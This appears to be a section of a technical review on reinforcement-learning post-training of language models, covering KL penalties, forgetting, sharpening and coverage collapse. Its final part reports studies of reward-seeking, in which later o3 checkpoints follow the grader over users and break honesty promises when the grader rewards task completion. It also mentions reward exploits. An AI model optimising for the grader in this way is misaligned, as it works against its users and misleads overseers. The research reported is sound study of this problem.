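On-policy sampling limits drift differently from a KL penalty. At the exact optimum of the standard objective, a rare exploit dominates once its reward is large enough relative to β. On-policy sampling suppresses an exploit only while it is rare. If a few lucky samples make the exploit more likely, it is sampled more often, and each sample reinforces it further, with nothing to pull the policy back toward the base model.

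### The closest policy that solves the task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training without a KL penalty still favors solutions close to the starting model. Their theory covers rewards of 0 or 1. Let π₀ be the starting model and P₀ the probability that it answers correctly. For any policy q that is always correct,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ restricted to correct responses) − log P₀

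The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest always-correct policy is the starting model with its wrong responses deleted and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. If the starting model is right 25% of the time, the distance to that policy is log 4, or 1.39. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest correct policy that the network can represent.

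As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum of the standard objective approaches the same policy. So in this theory, training with no penalty ends in the same place as training with a vanishingly small one. This result doesn't help when the checker accepts some wrong answers, because the closest accepted policy also keeps those answers in their original proportions.

The proof treats each update as a complete fit to the policy's correct samples. Real training takes small steps, and by the formula above, small steps favor whichever correct response is already more common. Take a prompt with two correct methods, which the starting model uses 20% and 5% of the time, and follow the expected gradient until accuracy reaches 99%:

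| Policy | Common correct method | Rare correct method | Wrong answers | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Closest policy with 99% accuracy | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 1.32 |
| Small on-policy gradient steps | 0.971 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 1.47 |
| Imitation of the rare method | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 2.91 |

On-policy training ends near, but not at, the closest solution, and it nearly eliminates the rarer method. Imitation can end much further away because whoever writes the demonstrations decides which method the model learns. Separately, Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the theory's conditions.

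### Forgetting with and without on-policy data

*RL's Razor* measures how much a model forgets while it learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO without a KL penalty (β = 0) and varying the training settings. They then tested each model on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, coding and instruction following. As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

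To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a much smaller task. They trained a network to recognize clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, counting any even label as correct for an image of an even digit. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured the network's accuracy on clothing. A curve based on KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments swapped, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The ordinary divergence explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the swapped divergence explained 71%.

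In the digit problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as much as RL. Forgetting therefore depends more on the outputs the model learns to produce than on the algorithm used to train it.

On-policy training also differs from SFT by pushing the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this effect separately from that of on-policy sampling on the chemistry task. On-policy training with only correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while training on other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

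Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with more models in *Retaining by Doing*, and tested the KL penalty directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, gain is the improvement on the trained task and loss is the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points, so a negative loss means the other tasks improved on average.

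| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it left the balance between gains and forgetting about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Clipping had no effect because the runs made only one update per batch. On-policy sampling is therefore the most likely reason the models forgot so little.

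One of their comparisons is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. Those answers come from the correct policy closest to the starting model, yet the trained models still forgot a great deal. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it was trained on another model's answers. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting to little or none. A likely explanation is that repeated training on a small fixed set of answers makes the model fit their accidental details, whereas fresh samples reflect the current model. If so, protection against forgetting depends on continued sampling as well as on data that starts out close to the model.

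Chen and colleagues also found a looser link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, which accounts for only about 27% of the variation. The small Llama model moved 70.6 nats from its starting point during GRPO training on Countdown, with no forgetting. During SFT on IFEval, it moved 61.1 nats and lost 26.2 points. Staying close to the starting point usually protects old skills, but a model can also move far in a direction that leaves them intact.

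Their simplified model of training, which represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, suggests when the protection should fail. If the policy has a separate curve for each, RL moves the new one and leaves the old one alone. If the policy has only one curve, RL causes slightly more forgetting than SFT. Even with two curves, RL starts to cause forgetting when the new task lies far from anything the policy does.

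These experiments show that on-policy sampling helps avoid damaging the model, but they all rewarded correct answers, so they don't test whether it protects against a bad reward. When Ackermann and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a run with an exploitable judge, the policy's accuracy collapsed even though it was still training on its own responses.

### Better results from fresh samples

On-policy methods also tend to beat offline ones on the task itself, and staying closer to the starting model is one possible explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this on Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of human preferences. The online version used the same preferences to train a reward model, used that model to rank 25 fresh summaries per post, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions started from the same supervised model and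 kept a reference model in the loss. The supervised model won 26.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, ordinary DPO 49.7% and online DPO 56.1%.

The paper proposes that another online round helps because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one, so limited data go further in training a judge. It also gives evidence that better regularization toward the reference model is not the whole reason. Two experiments removed the difference in difficulty. With two-word summaries, which are about as hard to write as to judge, the advantage of another online round shrank to about one point. The advantage disappeared when the reward counted words matching a hidden reference summary, which made judging about as hard as writing. In this setting, then, fresh samples improved quality mainly by letting the policy learn from a better reward.

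### Low-rank updates

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (2023), Sun, Gupta and Iyyer suggested that restricting training to low-rank updates also limits drift. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, adjusting only low-rank matrices that amounted to 0.2% of its parameters. The supervised model won 37.0% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Low-rank PPO won 48.2% without a KL penalty and 46.7% or 47.5% with one, depending on how the code estimated the penalty.

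They lacked the resources to test this by removing the penalty while training all the weights. The runs lasted only about 100 steps, so short training could explain the result equally well. Low-rank training also isn't always enough without the penalty. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone, removing the penalty cost their low-rank policies nearly all of their advantage on one of three datasets.

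Later work suggests that low rank is a weak restriction on RL. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds, across eight models and seven algorithms, that the single most important direction in a weight update recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the updates in their experiments had full rank. These findings can both hold if the other directions in a full-rank update contribute little to the gain. In that case, a low-rank limit would still allow most of the changes RL would have made without it, whether they improve the model or exploit the reward.

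### Whether training only sharpens the model

If a policy can reinforce only what it samples, training on checkable answers might do no more than make existing solutions more frequent. Researchers call this sharpening and usually test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

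Suppose a test has two questions. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the policy solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| Trained policy | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained policy does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. With enough attempts, the base model can solve both questions, while the trained policy can solve only one.

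Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Yao and colleagues, summarizing the debate, write that RLVR-trained models scored higher than their base models at small k but lower at large k. Other groups reported that entropy collapses during training, so the policy explores less and less. DeepSeekMath had earlier reported that RL improved majority-vote accuracy but not the share of questions with at least one right answer, which is consistent with this pattern.

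Large-k scores can also mislead, because a model can be right by luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would reveal lucky guesses. There is no sharp line between lacking an ability and showing it extremely rarely, because a language model gives every text some probability. A claim that training added a new ability therefore always depends on how many attempts the base model gets.

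The main evidence for expansion comes from longer runs. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, reported that training could reach and fill new regions of the solution space if it continued long enough, and attributed earlier negative results to stopping too soon. Another group found that RLVR occasionally produces correct solutions absent from all of the base model's samples.

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides with the formula for expected changes in score. Suppose a solution can begin with one of three openings. Opening A has probability 0.5 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time. Opening B has probability 0.499 and leads to one 10% of the time. Opening C has probability 0.001 and always leads to one. The policy's average success is 35%, so the expected increase in A's score is about 190 times the increase in C's. In this first stage, A displaces B and C barely changes,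 which looks like sharpening.

Once B's probability is close to zero, average success is about 60%, and A is no longer better than average. C is still better than average, so its probability now rises while A's falls. This second stage looks like expansion, but it starts about 300 times more slowly than the first. If the policy samples C once in a thousand responses, training also needs many samples to include it. Short runs would therefore mostly show sharpening and long ones might show expansion, which fits the reported results.

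The account is plausible, but it describes average updates to a single token and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also assumes that C keeps enough probability through the first stage for the second to begin. With a limited number of samples, training may reduce C's probability too far for that.

### An anchor that moves with the policy

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how severe that loss can be. They measure coverage by how many samples a policy needs, on average, to produce a response with the highest possible reward. For REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, they construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples. During training the average reward rises at every step, yet the best response becomes exponentially rare. Recovering from this and getting within ε of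 the best reward takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1/√ε)

For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000, ignoring the unknown constants. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause. How much training changes a response's probability depends on how probable it already is, so a common response that is nearly as good can displace a better but less common one.

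A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to get within ε of the best reward, β has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak constrains the policy only after coverage has become very poor.

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each round then makes only a modest improvement, which is easy to compute accurately. If solved exactly, t rounds reach the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of β/t, but they pass through different intermediate policies, and in none of these is the best response rarer than it was in the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that if the rounds are solved approximately but accurately enough, then for most prompts the policy still gives the best response at least half as often as the base model did. With β = 1 and a starting model that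 needs six samples, getting within 0.01 of the best reward takes about 250 rounds.

The proof that ordinary training steps can solve each round assumes a simplified policy with fixed internal features and a reward that is linear in them. The collapse is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often it happens in real runs. The theory does give a reason for resetting the reference, which ProRL did because the penalty had come to dominate the loss and slow learning. It also helps explain why resets have sometimes beaten every fixed β that experimenters tried.

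An anchor of this kind limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the base model. In the theory, the "best" response is the one with the highest training reward. If that response is an exploit, resets lead the policy to it just as reliably as to a good one.

### The reward's influence in strong models

Evidence suggests that the details of the reward leave more of a trace in the finished model than they would if anchoring and the starting model explained nearly everything. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They tested whether a model does what its users and developers want, or what it believes the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward. Because the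 two usually coincide, the researchers made them conflict.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, graders prefer one coding style and users another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then writes in the style its documents attributed to graders, the model is following the grader's preferences. The method correctly identified whose preferences the model followed when tested on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership.

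Across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run. A separate test made the model choose between completing a task and keeping an explicit promise of honesty:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
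|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended more than the early one's on what it thought the reward was. It kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it was not simply less honest. Training on reward hacking had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

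The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so the amount of RL, the tasks or the models could explain the different results.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies which behaviors RL makes more common, using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average of a trait changes under selection. The equation's main term is the covariance between the trait and success, which is similar to the covariance between reward and quality that governs tilted policies. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The starting model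 and the reward both matter, because the correlation depends on which responses the policy already gives and how the reward scores them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simplified example shows why it might. If 1,000 updates all come from one environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10, while the general habit can still benefit from all 1,000. Longer training adds to this advantage, because a trait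 keeps spreading as long as it is correlated with higher reward.

In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. On-policy training can reinforce reward-seeking reasoning only after the policy produces it, which delays that outcome but doesn't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues also expect longer training to favor reward-seeking, and the trend they measured is consistent with this. But they followed a single run and did not vary the range of environments, so the prediction about variety still rests mainly on theory.
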